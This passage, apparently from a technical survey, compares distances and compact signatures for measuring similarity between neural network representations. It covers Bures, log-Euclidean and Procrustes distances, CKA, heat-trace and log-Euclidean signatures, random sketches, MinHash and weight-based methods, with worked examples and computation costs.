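These figures assume one row per input and, as before, count any eigenvalue or singular value decomposition as d³ multiplications. The totals differ by a factor of more than 500 because the affine-invariant and Bures distances need a matrix product and a decomposition for every pair. Procrustes distance on the same activations takes 6.8 × 10¹⁷ multiplications, so switching to either of these distances saves less than half of them. The saving grows with n, and with one row per token, a Procrustes comparison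 takes about 120 times as many multiplications as a Bures comparison.

Frobenius and log-Euclidean distances also make later analysis easier, because each matrix can be written as a list of 8.4 million numbers (the diagonal and the entries above it, with the off-diagonal entries multiplied by √2). Clustering, principal component analysis and nearest-neighbour search work on these lists directly. Shnitzer, Yurochkin and colleagues (2022), in *Log-Euclidean Signatures for Intrinsic Distances Between Unaligned Datasets*, chose the log-Euclidean distance partly because it takes less computation. It shares several properties with the affine-invariant distance. For example, it stays the same when both matrices are rotated or rescaled in the same way, though it can change under other shared linear maps.

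The choice of distance can change which models appear closest. *A Riemannian Revisiting of Structure–Function Mapping Based on Eigenmodes* compares matrices of brain activity from 100 people. The rows and columns are brain regions, which correspond from person to person as units do between checkpoints. The Euclidean and Riemannian distances gave the same nearest neighbour for only nine people. This doesn't show which distance is better, but it means that a ranking of models may change if the distance does.

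### Zero eigenvalues

The two logarithmic distances fail if a covariance has an eigenvalue of zero, because zero has no logarithm and a matrix with a zero eigenvalue has no inverse. A covariance built from n centred inputs has at most n − 1 nonzero eigenvalues, so at least one eigenvalue is zero whenever n is no larger than d. A ReLU unit that never activates also produces a zero eigenvalue, however large n is.

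The usual solution is to add a small constant γ to every eigenvalue, replacing A with A + γI. Shnitzer and colleagues use values between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁵, and recommend a larger γ for very noisy data, where the eigenvalues that represent noise are larger. Their matrices have a largest eigenvalue of 1, but feature covariances have no fixed scale, so it makes sense to set γ as a fraction of the average variance of the units, with the same γ for every model.

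Even though γ is small, its value can strongly affect the squared log-Euclidean distance. A direction whose variance is 0 in one checkpoint and 1 in the next adds 339 to that distance with γ = 10⁻⁸, but 133 with γ = 10⁻⁵. A direction whose variance rises from 1 to 4 adds only 1.9. A single unit that becomes active can therefore outweigh large changes in dozens of other units, and a result that holds only for one value of γ probably reflects directions with almost no variance.

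Frobenius and Bures distances don't need γ. A direction whose variance rises from 0 to v adds v² to the squared Frobenius distance and v to the squared Bures distance. Bures is therefore a reasonable compromise when there are few inputs, since it puts less weight than Frobenius on the largest variances and stays finite as the smallest approach zero.

### What a rotation does to the four distances

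In the four-input example, the original table has feature covariance A = diag(4, 1), so unit 1 has variance 4, unit 2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 0. (Dividing by n = 4 instead of n − 1 keeps the numbers round.) Halving unit 1's values and doubling unit 2's gives B = diag(1, 4).

The diagonal entries of A − B are 3 and −3, so the Frobenius distance is √18, or 4.24. The logarithms of the variances differ by log 4 = 1.39 in each unit, so the log-Euclidean distance is 1.39 × √2 = 1.96. The eigenvalues of A⁻¹B are 1/4 and 4, so the affine-invariant distance is also 1.96. These two distances agree whenever the covariances have the same eigenvectors. The squared Bures distance is 5 + 5 − 2 × (2 + 2) = 2.

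Swapping the two units also gives diag(1, 4). Any distance between feature covariances therefore gives the swapped and rescaled tables the same score, even though only the rescaling changes how the layer arranges its inputs. The table below adds the 45° rotation, whose covariance has rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5).

| Distance from the original | Units swapped | Rotated by 45° | Unit 1 halved, unit 2 doubled |
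|---|---|---|---|
| Frobenius | 4.24 | 3.00 | 4.24 |
| Log-Euclidean | 1.96 | 1.39 | 1.96 |
| Affine-invariant | 1.96 | 1.44 | 1.96 |
| Squared Bures | 2.00 | 0.94 | 2.00 |
| Difference between sorted eigenvalues | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared Bures between Gram matrices (divided by n) | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

A distance of 4.24 between two checkpoints reflects a real change. Unit 1 has lost three quarters of its variance and unit 2's variance has quadrupled, which matters to a researcher who follows individual units. The same distance is meaningless for two independently trained networks, because renaming or rotating the units of one network can reduce it to zero without changing that network's output. The 45° column shows the problem more clearly, since the distance from the original to a rotated copy depends only on the angle.

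### Comparing independent networks

Procrustes distance avoids the problem by finding the best rotation for each pair of models, but it needs the cross-covariance XᵀY. A program can accumulate this matrix in batches if it runs both models side by side, but holding one for each of the 2,878,800 pairs would take 193 TB, so in practice the activations have to stay on disk.

The feature covariance still has a part in this approach. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, multiply each centred table by

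αI + (1 − α)(XᵀX)^(−1/2)

before finding the rotation. At α = 1 this changes nothing and gives ordinary Procrustes distance. At α = 0 it whitens the table, making all the units uncorrelated with equal variance, and the resulting distance is the arccosine of the mean canonical correlation. Values in between give a regularised form of CCA. The whitening happens once per model, and the resulting distances obey the triangle inequality for every α, which the usual scores from CCA, CKA and RSA do not.

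These distances can need many inputs to estimate. Williams and colleagues found that the rotation-invariant distance between flattened convolutional layers was still rising at 10,000 images, the whole CIFAR-10 test set. A distance measured on 2,000 images is therefore not comparable with one measured on 10,000.

Another measure compares only the eigenvalues of the feature covariances, which no rotation can change. Each model then needs just d numbers, and Shnitzer and colleagues prove that the distance between the sorted log-eigenvalues of two matrices never exceeds their log-Euclidean distance. But this measure can't distinguish the rescaled table in the example from the original, because both have eigenvalues 4 and 1, so the distance between them is zero.

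Gram matrices, whose rows and columns stand for the shared inputs, avoid both problems. All four distances apply to them. Linear CKA is already a version of the first, because Harvey and colleagues show that

CKA = 1 − ½ × (Frobenius distance between K/‖K‖ and L/‖L‖)²

where K and L are the centred Gram matrices. The logarithmic distances are harder to use here. A Gram matrix has rank at most d, so with 10,000 inputs and 4,096 units at least 5,904 of its eigenvalues are zero, and a large part of the distance would depend on γ. Centring adds a zero eigenvalue even when there are few inputs. Bures distance has no such difficulty.

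### Why Bures distance between Gram matrices equals Procrustes distance

Harvey and colleagues prove that the Bures distance between two centred Gram matrices is exactly the Procrustes distance between the representations. The two formulas, with K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, are

Bures² = tr K + tr L − 2 tr (K^(1/2)LK^(1/2))^(1/2)

Procrustes² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 × (sum of the singular values of XᵀY)

The first two terms match because the trace of XXᵀ is the sum of the squared entries of X. We still need to show that the last terms match.

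The singular values of XᵀY are the square roots of the eigenvalues of XᵀYYᵀX. Suppose that v is an eigenvector of this matrix with a nonzero eigenvalue λ:

XᵀYYᵀXv = λv

Multiplying both sides by X gives

XXᵀYYᵀ(Xv) = λ(Xv)

so λ is also an eigenvalue of KL, with eigenvector Xv. The same step works with K^(1/2) in place of X. If z is an eigenvector of K^(1/2)LK^(1/2) with eigenvalue λ, multiplying by K^(1/2) shows that K^(1/2)z is an eigenvector of KL with the same eigenvalue. A comparison of ranks confirms that no nonzero eigenvalues appear or disappear along the way. All three matrices therefore have the same nonzero eigenvalues, and the sum of their square roots is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY in one formula and the trace in the other.

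The squared Procrustes distance between the original and rescaled tables was 8. Dividing the Gram matrices by n = 4 also divides the squared Bures distance by 4, which gives the 2.00 in the last row of the table above.

The squared Bures distance between the feature covariances of these two tables is also 2.00, but only by coincidence, as the column for swapped units shows. Transposing the theorem shows that the feature version is the Procrustes distance when one may rotate the inputs but must leave the units fixed. It therefore suits two checkpoints run on different samples of text, but not two independent networks run on the same text.

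Bures distance is a metric between matrices of equal size, and all Gram matrices on the same n inputs are the same size. Because of the equality, the singular-value formula therefore obeys the triangle inequality even for layers of different widths, without projecting them to a common width first. Harvey and colleagues add that the result is the same as padding the narrower table with columns of zeros.

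It also allows a choice between an n by n and a d by d calculation, which give the same answer. At 10,000 inputs, the d by d calculation, which uses the cross-covariance, needs less computation. At 1,000 inputs, a program can store the square root of each Gram matrix and then needs 2n³, or 2 × 10⁹, multiplications per pair. The cross-covariance calculation needs 8.6 × 10¹⁰, about 43 times as many.

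For more inputs, an approximation to the Bures distance takes less computation. The Bures distance is the smallest value of ‖K^(1/2) − L^(1/2)U‖ over all orthogonal matrices U. Fixing U at the identity removes the search and leaves the Euclidean distance between two matrix square roots, which are computed once per model. For the feature covariances of the original and the 45° rotation, the approximate squared distance is 1.00 and the exact value is 0.94. Applied to the Gram matrices of all 2,400 representations, the approximation would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ multiplications, about 370 times fewer than exact Procrustes distance.

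Harvey and colleagues call the cosine version of Bures distance the normalized Bures similarity (NBS), which runs from 0 to 1. They show that if the cosine between two square roots is c, NBS lies between c and √(1 − (1 − c)²). At c = 0.9 this range is 0.90 to 0.995, which is narrow enough for c to be a useful approximation. At c = 0.5 it is 0.50 to 0.87, so a low c doesn't prove that two models differ. One could compute c for all pairs and then calculate NBS exactly for the doubtful ones.

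NBS and CKA are similar but not interchangeable. For the original and rescaled tables, NBS is 16/20 = 0.80, while CKA is 0.47. Harvey and colleagues found that the two could differ by a factor of two or three on randomly generated matrices. The bounds they proved relating the two depend on the ranks of the Gram matrices and become very loose for wide layers. They don't claim that Bures geometry is better in general, and say that whether Euclidean geometry is good enough depends on the application.

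### Riemannian distances between brains and models

Shahbazi and colleagues tested the affine-invariant distance (which they call the Riemannian distance) mainly on brain recordings. Their matrices are Gram matrices with one row for each experimental condition, such as a category of picture. In their opening example of three 2 by 2 matrices, the first is closer to the third by Frobenius distance (0.3, against 0.4 to the second) but closer to the second by Riemannian distance (0.75, against 1.40 to the third).

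Their main simulation tested how many voxels (small volumes of brain tissue that a scanner measures) each measure needs to detect that two matrices are related. They took covariances from ten visual areas in real recordings, generated responses for 1,000 voxels from each, and kept random subsets. They then shuffled the condition labels many times to test whether a subset's matrix resembled the original more than expected by chance. The Riemannian distance needed the fewest voxels, followed by linear CKA. The order was the same in a companion test of telling two areas apart, and Frobenius distance did poorly. Since Frobenius is also a distance, the Riemannian distance's advantage comes from its geometry and not merely from using a distance instead of a correlation.

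On two public sets of brain scans, the Riemannian distance was also more consistent between repeated runs than almost all the alternatives, and it separated different brain areas better. Another simulation, with 50 artificial subjects, linked two areas through a ReLU function. Only the Riemannian distance detected the link when there were few conditions relative to voxels, but distance correlation did best when there were many conditions.

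For artificial networks, Shahbazi and colleagues repeated a test from Kornblith and colleagues. They trained copies of a convolutional network from different random weights and checked whether each layer of one copy was most similar to the same layer of another. They report that the Riemannian distance matched corresponding layers more accurately than CKA.

These results favour the distance when there are few inputs and many units. The distance requires matrices without zero eigenvalues, so there must be fewer conditions than voxels or units. Brain scans with a few dozen conditions normally meet this requirement, but the running example doesn't, because it has 10,000 inputs and only 4,096 units.

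One argument for the distance, its invariance to a shared linear map, suits feature covariances better than Gram matrices. Shahbazi and colleagues value this invariance because a downstream neuron might mix the signals from two areas in the same way. But a neuron combines the responses of units, whereas the map combines conditions when it is applied to a Gram matrix.

rsatoolbox's *Riemannian Distances* documents a ready-made version for RSA. The toolbox describes the measure as stable but somewhat more expensive than its others, since each comparison includes an optimisation that mixes a noise matrix into one of the two matrices. It returns the negative of the distance, so the best possible score is 0.

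### Bures distance between groups of inputs

Feature covariances can also help compare independent networks if one first compares the covariances only within each network, where all inputs share the same units. Kuoch, Chou and colleagues (2023) used this approach in *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds* on ten image networks with the same architecture, ResNet-50. Three learned from labelled images and seven without labels. The test images showed 64 objects from eight broad categories, in varying sizes, positions and orientations.

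For each network, Kuoch and colleagues computed one covariance per category at the final pooling layer and averaged the Bures distances between the eight covariances. They first divided each covariance by its trace, so that the total variance of a category would not affect the result. The squared distance then becomes

2 − 2 × (sum of the singular values of A^(1/2)B^(1/2)) / √(tr A × tr B)

which is 0.4 for diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 4). Multiplying either matrix by a constant leaves it unchanged.

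The categories varied along more similar directions in the networks trained without labels than in those trained with them. This difference disappeared when Kuoch and colleagues assigned the images to eight groups at random, so it depends on the categories and isn't a general property of the layers. However, the three networks trained with labels also classified ImageNet photographs more accurately (76 to 79 per cent) than the seven others (64 to 75 per cent), so the comparison can't separate the effect of labels from the effect of accuracy.

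They then compared the networks with recordings from two visual areas of macaque monkeys, V4 and IT. For each system they tabulated the distances between its category covariances, then correlated the networks' tables with the monkeys'. The networks trained without labels matched the monkeys better, while ordinary RSA on individual images gave both kinds of network similar scores.

This procedure does not require matching units between systems. Comparing many models also takes very little compute, because each model needs only one table, and a table for eight categories has only 28 distinct distances. However, the procedure ignores everything except the relative shapes of the chosen groups. Those shapes are somewhat related to what a network can do. Kuoch and colleagues predicted that when two categories have similar covariances, a linear regression trained on one, for example to read off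 an object's position, would also work on the other, and the data supported this. But the covariance distance did not predict a related quantity, the gap in error between fitting two categories jointly and fitting them separately.

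## Signatures computed once per model

Storing Gram matrices or matrix logarithms lets a program do most of its work once per model, but these matrices are large. In the running example, a Gram matrix takes up 400 MB and half of a symmetric matrix logarithm 34 MB. A signature usually has a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. With 1,000 numbers it takes up 4 KB, and comparing all 2,878,800 pairs of such signatures takes about 2.9 × 10⁹ multiplications, about one-sixtieth of the number needed to form a single cross-covariance. Nearest-neighbour search, which avoids comparing every pair, also works well with short vectors.

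Linear CKA can in principle be computed from one signature per model, because it depends only on the distance between two normalised Gram matrices, each computed from a single representation. The difficulty is compressing each matrix from 100 million numbers to 1,000, and methods differ mainly in what they discard.

### The heat-trace signature

Tsitsulin, Munkhoeva and colleagues (2019), in *The Shape of Data*, treat a layer's activation vectors as a cloud of points and summarise the cloud's shape. Their measure is the Multi-Scale Intrinsic Distance (IMD). It starts by linking each input to its five nearest neighbours, which gives a graph with one node per input. The normalised Laplacian of this graph is the n by n matrix

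L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2)

where A has a 1 for every linked pair of inputs and a 0 elsewhere, and the diagonal matrix D holds each input's number of links.

The Laplacian describes how heat would flow along the links. The heat trace adds up the heat that remains where it started after a time t, and it depends only on the eigenvalues λᵢ of L:

heat trace(t) = sum over i of e^(−λᵢt)

The heat trace equals the number of inputs at t = 0 and falls towards the number of separate clusters in the graph as t grows. In the original table of the four-input example, linking each input to its single nearest neighbour joins "cat" to "dog" and "car" to "bus", which gives two clusters. The Laplacian then has eigenvalues 0, 0, 2 and 2, so the heat trace is 2 + 2e^(−2t), which falls from 4 towards 2.

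The signature is a list of heat-trace values at different times, and IMD is the largest weighted difference between two such lists:

IMD = maximum over t of e^(−2(t + 1/t)) × |heat trace of X − heat trace of Y|

The weight peaks at t = 1 and is close to zero outside the range 0.1 to 10, so IMD mainly reflects medium-sized structure. IMD is a lower bound on the spectral Gromov–Wasserstein distance, and it avoids the search which that distance requires over all the ways of pairing the points of one cloud with those of the other.

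Computing all the eigenvalues of a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix takes about 10¹² multiplications, so Tsitsulin and colleagues estimate the heat trace with random vectors. For a square matrix M, if the entries of v are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, then vᵀMv averages to the trace of M. They use 100 such vectors and approximate each vᵀMv in ten steps, multiplying a vector by L at each step. Since L has at most 110,000 nonzero entries here, the whole estimate takes about 10⁸ multiplications. The theoretical guarantee for an error of 1 per cent requires at least 10,000 vectors, but they measured errors of about 0.1 per cent with 100.

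They describe the total computation as nearly linear in the number of inputs, which is true only if the neighbour search is approximate. An exact search takes n²d, or 4.1 × 10¹¹, multiplications per representation, about 4,000 times as many as computing the heat trace requires.

### The log-Euclidean signature

The log-Euclidean signature (LES) of Shnitzer and colleagues also uses eigenvalues, but keeps them as separate numbers. It takes four steps:

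1. Fill an n by n table with exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/σ²), where σ² is twice the median squared distance between inputs.
2. Divide each entry (i, j) by the sums of rows i and j. This reduces the influence of regions where the inputs happen to be dense.
3. Add up the rows of the new table, and divide each entry (i, j) by the square root of the product of the sums of rows i and j. The result is a symmetric matrix W, the diffusion operator.
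4. Find the K largest eigenvalues of W (200 or 500 in their experiments), add a small constant γ to each and take the logarithm.

W has the same eigenvalues as a random walk that moves from input to input and is more likely to take short steps. The largest eigenvalue is always 1, and how quickly the others fall depends on how many clusters and directions the cloud has. The LES distance between two representations is the Euclidean distance between their lists of K logarithms.

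LES and IMD weight the eigenvalues differently. LES compares their logarithms one by one, while IMD adds up all the terms at each time t before comparing. At a given t, an increase in one eigenvalue can therefore cancel a decrease in another in IMD. Shnitzer and colleagues compared the two on artificial point clouds shaped like rings with two or three dimensions. IMD mostly reflected the number of dimensions, while LES also responded to the thickness of the ring and varied less with the number of points.

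### Why LES is a lower bound

The log-Euclidean distance between two diffusion operators compares them entry by entry, so it requires matching inputs. LES drops this requirement but gives only a lower bound on the distance. Shnitzer and colleagues derive the bound from a general theorem about symmetric matrices, but a shorter argument is enough here.

Let A and B be the logarithms of the two operators, with eigenvalues a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … and b₁ ≥ b₂ ≥ …. Then

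‖A − B‖² = sum of aᵢ² + sum of bᵢ² − 2 tr(AB)

and only the last term depends on the eigenvectors. If uᵢ and vⱼ are the unit eigenvectors of A and B, then

tr(AB) = sum over i and j of aᵢbⱼ(uᵢ · vⱼ)²

The numbers (uᵢ · vⱼ)² form a table whose rows and columns all sum to 1. Every such table is a weighted average of permutations, each of which pairs every aᵢ with exactly one bⱼ. So tr(AB) can't exceed the sum for the best single pairing, which matches the largest a with the largest b, the next largest with the next largest, and so on. Therefore

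‖A − B‖² ≥ sum over i of (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

Keeping only the K largest eigenvalues removes terms that are zero or positive from the right-hand side, so the inequality still holds.

Reordering one model's inputs doesn't change its eigenvalues, so the bound applies to every matching of the inputs. A large LES distance therefore means that the two operators differ under every matching, but they may also differ when the distance is small.

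### Estimating the eigenvalues

LES saves computation by approximating W with a matrix of low rank, using the Nyström method. A program draws a random n by M table Ω, makes its columns perpendicular unit vectors, and computes Y = WΩ. The approximation is

W ≈ Y(ΩᵀY)⁻¹Yᵀ

which has rank at most M and is exact if W itself has rank M or less and Ω captures all its directions. Shnitzer and colleagues set M = 2K. The calculation takes about Mn² + M²n multiplications, or 4.2 × 10¹⁰ for K = 200, compared with 10¹² for a full decomposition.

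The expected total error in the K eigenvalues is at most K/(M − K − 1) times the sum of the eigenvalues left out. With K = 200 and M = 400, this factor is almost 1. But LES uses the eigenvalues' logarithms, and the bound on their total error is also divided by λ_K + γ, where λ_K is the smallest eigenvalue kept. If the eigenvalues fall slowly, the thousands left out can add up to hundreds of times λ_K, making the bound too loose to be useful. A larger σ makes the eigenvalues fall faster but blurs fine structure.

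Even with this approximation, LES doesn't need much less arithmetic than CKA with stored Gram matrices, because filling the n by n table alone takes 4.1 × 10¹¹ multiplications. Its advantage is in memory, since 200 numbers take up less than 1 KB. A program can also compute W in batches of rows without storing the whole matrix, but it then has to compute the rows more than once for the two normalisations.

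### Tests on neural networks

Shnitzer and colleagues repeated the layer-matching test of Kornblith and colleagues with ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network, which they trained on CIFAR-10.

| Measure | Correct matches, same 10,000 images | Correct matches, different random subsets |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97.3% | Not possible |
| LES | 96% | 95.8% |
| IMD | 85.2% | 81% |

LES matched layers almost as well as CKA without using information about which input produced each activation. However, the test with different inputs was mild, because each copy received between 7,000 and 10,000 of the same 10,000 test images, so any two copies shared at least 4,000. Layer matching also suits eigenvalue signatures, because layers at different depths tend to have activation clouds of different shapes. The test doesn't show whether LES can detect that two copies of the same layer have learned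 different things.

A smaller test on two copies of LeNet, an early convolutional network, gave a similar ranking. With LES, every pair of matching layers was closer than any pair of layers at different depths, whereas with IMD, some neighbouring layers were closer than matching ones.

Another experiment used embeddings from networks that learn new image classes from one to ten examples each. For each new task, Shnitzer and colleagues measured the average distance between its embeddings and those of ten training tasks, and correlated this distance with accuracy. On FC100, a data set whose test classes differ strongly from its training classes, the correlation was between −0.93 and −0.95 for LES and between −0.18 and −0.30 for IMD. On an easier data set, the LES correlation was weaker, about −0.7.

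Signatures also saved time in this experiment. Scoring a new task with LES took about 20 seconds, nearly all of it spent computing the new task's signature. Gromov–Wasserstein distance predicted accuracy about as well, but it had to be computed for all ten pairs, which took about 1,500 seconds.

### Different representations with equal eigenvalues

Suppose a layer has one unit and four inputs: cat, dog, car and bus. One model gives the responses X = (1, 1, −1, −1) and another gives Y = (1, −1, 1, −1). The first model separates animals from vehicles, while the second groups cats with cars and dogs with buses. Their Gram matrices are

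| XXᵀ | cat | dog | car | bus | | YYᵀ | cat | dog | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | | cat | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| dog | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | | dog | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| car | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | | car | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| bus | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | | bus | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

Both matrices have eigenvalues 4, 0, 0 and 0. But XᵀY = 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, so the CKA between the two models is 0, the lowest possible score. The LES distance is also 0, which for a distance means a perfect match. With σ² = 8, for example, both diffusion operators have eigenvalues 1, 0.245, 0 and 0. The heat traces are also equal, because each cloud consists of two points at 1 and two at −1.

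Shnitzer and colleagues acknowledge that clouds of different shapes can have equal eigenvalues, but say this rarely happens in practice. A more common problem when two networks receive the same inputs is that their clouds have the same shape but the inputs are arranged differently within it. For example, if two networks each sort photographs into ten equal clusters, one by subject and the other by background, they could have almost the same signature.

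This is a serious weakness when comparing what networks have learned about particular inputs. It also allows eigenvalue signatures to compare models tested on different inputs, so they make most sense when no common test set exists.

### Random sketches that keep track of the inputs

A signature can keep the identity of the inputs by using random numbers that all the models share. Let g and h be two random vectors with one entry per input, each entry being +1 or −1 with equal probability. For every representation, a program computes

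s(X) = (Xᵀg) · (Xᵀh)

where X is the centred table. Repeating this with k independent pairs of vectors gives a signature of k numbers. Every model has to use the same k pairs, which is easy to arrange by generating them from one random seed.

The products of matching entries average to the inner product between the two Gram matrices, which is the numerator of CKA. With K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ, the definition becomes

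s(X) = gᵀKh = sum over i and j of gᵢhⱼKᵢⱼ

and so

s(X)s(Y) = sum over i, j, l and m of gᵢgₗ × hⱼhₘ × KᵢⱼLₗₘ

The average of gᵢgₗ is 1 if i = l and 0 otherwise, because different entries are independent and have mean 0. The same is true of hⱼhₘ. Since g and h are independent of each other, the average of the whole product is the product of these two averages, and only the terms with i = l and j = m remain:

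average of s(X)s(Y) = sum over i and j of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ = ‖XᵀY‖²

If h and g were the same vector, this average would also include the product of the two traces, which is large even for unrelated models.

The same argument with Y = X shows that s(X)² averages to ‖XXᵀ‖², so the cosine between two signatures estimates linear CKA. For the models X = (1, 1, −1, −1) and Y = (1, −1, 1, −1), the product s(X)s(Y) is 16 in an eighth of draws, −16 in an eighth, and 0 in the rest. It averages to 0, as it should, so the sketch, unlike eigenvalues, can distinguish these two models.

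This construction is a Random Maclaurin sketch. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) uses the same kind of sketch to compare training tasks through their gradients. In that paper, the large matrices are averages of gradient outer products, and the sketch estimates the inner product of two of them without forming either matrix.

### Accuracy and cost of a sketch

Averaging k independent products divides the variance by k, so halving the error takes four times as many vectors. If many directions contribute to the Gram matrices, the standard error of the cosine is about (1 − c²)/√k, where c is the true CKA. With k = 1,000, this is 0.032 for unrelated models and 0.006 for models with a CKA of 0.9. A sketch of this length can separate similar from dissimilar models, but it can't reliably rank two pairs of models whose scores are 0.30 and 0.32.

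The error is larger when a few directions account for most of the variance, as often happens in language models. It comes from the random vectors, so using more inputs doesn't reduce it. One way to measure it is to split the signature into two halves of 500 numbers, estimate CKA from each, and compare the estimates.

Each pair of vectors requires two products with X, so a signature takes about 2ndk multiplications. For k = 1,000, this is 8.2 × 10¹⁰ per representation and about 2 × 10¹⁴ for all 2,400. The table compares this count with those for the other signatures and for exact CKA. Its figures are based on an exact neighbour search and 250 time points for IMD, K = 200 for LES, and a stored diffusion operator.

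| Method | Once per representation | Per pair | Stored per representation | Total for the example | Keeps the inputs' identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA, stored Gram matrices | n²d | n² | 400 MB | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | Yes |
| IMD | n²d | 250 | 1 KB | 9.8 × 10¹⁴ | No |
| LES | n²d + 2Kn² | 200 | 0.8 KB | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | No |
| Random sketch, k = 1,000 | 2ndk | 1,000 | 4 KB | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ | Yes |

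The sketch needs fewer multiplications than a Gram matrix as long as k is less than n/2, or 5,000 here. Its advantage grows with the number of inputs, n, because its computation grows in proportion to n, while the Gram matrix's grows in proportion to n². With one row per token, the sketches for all 2,400 representations take 2 × 10¹⁶ multiplications, about 3 per cent of the number needed to run the models.

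A program can also build the sketch batch by batch without saving any activations. Centring X usually requires the mean of each unit, which is unknown until the last batch, but centring g and h instead has exactly the same effect. The program then only has to keep running totals of Xᵀg and Xᵀh, which take up 33 MB for 1,000 pairs of vectors.

Approximating the Gram matrix itself requires much more storage. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) calculates that preserving the whole matrix for 5,000 prompts to within an error of 0.1 takes about 850 random dimensions. Storing 850 numbers for each prompt requires more than 4 million numbers per representation.

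A sketch of X can only estimate quantities that depend on inner products between Gram matrices. Sketching the table Q_X from the section on canonical correlation gives an estimate of mean squared CCA. Procrustes distance needs the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, which the sketch doesn't provide. Like CKA, the sketch of X also emphasizes the directions of largest variance.

### Hashing the inputs that activate each unit

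The measures so far treat the layer as a whole. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) instead gives each unit a signature that records which inputs it is active on. A ReLU unit is active on an input if its output is above zero. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number doesn't change when it is active, so the signature stays the same, whereas CKA counts this rescaling as a difference.

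If the numbers in the original four-input table were the values entering two ReLU units, unit 1 would be active on "cat" and "dog", and unit 2 on "cat" and "car". One input activates both units and three activate at least one, so the units' Jaccard index, calculated as for neighbour lists, is 1/3. Halving unit 1's values and doubling unit 2's doesn't change which inputs activate each unit. But after the 45° rotation, both units are active on "cat" and "dog", so the method isn't invariant to rotation.

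MinHash shortens these sets. A program puts all the inputs in a random order and records, for each unit, the position of the first input that activates it. Two units get the same value with a probability equal to their Jaccard index, because each input that activates at least one of them is equally likely to come first among those inputs, and the two values match exactly when the one that comes first activates both units. In the example, this happens when "cat" comes before both "dog" and "car", which has a probability of 1/3. The share of matches over many random orders estimates the index.

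Kutomanov proves that 738 random orders are enough to rank two Jaccard distances correctly with 95 per cent confidence if the distances differ by 0.1, and that 2,951 are enough if they differ by 0.05. This guarantee covers only one comparison. Matching two layers of 2,048 units each involves 4.2 million distances, and by the same reasoning, ranking all of them correctly at a difference of 0.1 would take about 3,800 orders.

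His estimates of storage and computation assume 2 million inputs. Recording the activity of 2,048 units as yes-or-no values takes 512 MB per layer, and comparing every unit with every other takes about 8 × 10¹² operations. With 738 hashes per unit, a layer takes about 6 MB and the comparison takes 3 × 10⁹ operations, about 2,700 times fewer. The actual speedup is smaller because a processor can compare 64 of the yes-or-no values in one instruction.

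With only 10,000 inputs, hashing makes the signatures longer, because one unit's activity takes 10,000 bits while 738 hashes of 32 bits each take 23,616. MinHash is therefore only worth using with well over 20,000 inputs.

After comparing the units, the method uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the best one-to-one matching between the two layers. This takes about d³ steps and has to run again for every pair of layers. For layers with 4,096 units, comparing the hashes and finding the matching takes about 8 × 10¹⁰ steps, roughly half the number of multiplications for a cross-covariance. So although each unit's signature is short, the method doesn't remove the T² term the way a single vector per layer does.

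It also applies to fewer models, because Kutomanov restricts it to ReLU networks of identical architecture. Most current language models use smoother activation functions with no sharp boundary between active and inactive, and the residual stream has no activation function at all.

### Signatures from weights

Some methods avoid running the models by comparing their weights. *Inner Product-based Neural Network Similarity* (2023) does this for convolutional networks. It writes each filter in a layer as a weighted sum of a few small filters, called atoms. If the networks share weighting coefficients and differ only in their atoms, the similarity between two layers reduces to the cosine between their atoms. The paper reports that this measure correlates strongly with activation-based measures and requires millions of times less computation.

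Counting multiplications supports a speed-up of that size. A layer might have nine atoms of 3 by 3 weights, or 81 numbers, so the cosine between two layers' atoms takes about 81 multiplications. If activations are averaged over positions, the cross-covariance of two 256-channel layers on 10,000 images takes 6.6 × 10⁸ multiplications. That is about 8 million times as many, not counting the computation needed to run the networks.

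The method is fast, but requiring shared coefficients greatly limits where it can be used. Networks trained independently have different coefficients, so their atoms alone are a poor guide to their activations. The method suits collections designed to share coefficients, for example when many users each adapt the atoms of one common network to their own data, but it can't be applied to 100 models downloaded from the internet.

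Lin, Herbst and Jegelka (2026), in *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs*, try to remove this condition by learning the signature. They describe each layer as a graph of all the computations leading up to it, and train a separate network to turn the graph into a short vector. The training targets are similarity scores, including CKA, that they measured on other models. The graph treats reordered units as equivalent, and it records attention weights only through products that don't depend on the internal choice of coordinates.

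Lin and colleagues tested the method on residual networks and vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Its vectors predicted the ranking of measured similarities better than those of earlier weight-based methods in three of four settings, and comparing a pair took about 37 times less time. A version that processes both networks together was more accurate, but it has to run for every pair. Both versions require a training collection of similar models with known scores, and Lin and colleagues recommend the method for repeated comparisons rather than single ones. The method is not yet an established substitute for measuring activations in large language models.

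Comparing raw weights can show whether two models share an origin, but not whether they represent inputs similarly. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026), a tool for tracing which language model another derives from, samples weights at the same positions in every model and stores them in a fingerprint of about 1.5 MB. A compressed copy of Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003. Two independently trained models could score near zero even if they arrange their inputs in nearly the same way, because their units are in different orders.

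### Signatures from outputs

Language models also allow a simple signature based on their predictions. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) takes the logarithm of the probability that each of 1,018 models assigns to each of 10,000 short texts, which gives a vector of 10,000 numbers per model. Subtracting each vector's average from its entries, then dividing the squared Euclidean distance between two vectors by the number of texts, gives approximately twice the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The approximation assumes that both models are close to the distribution that the texts came from.

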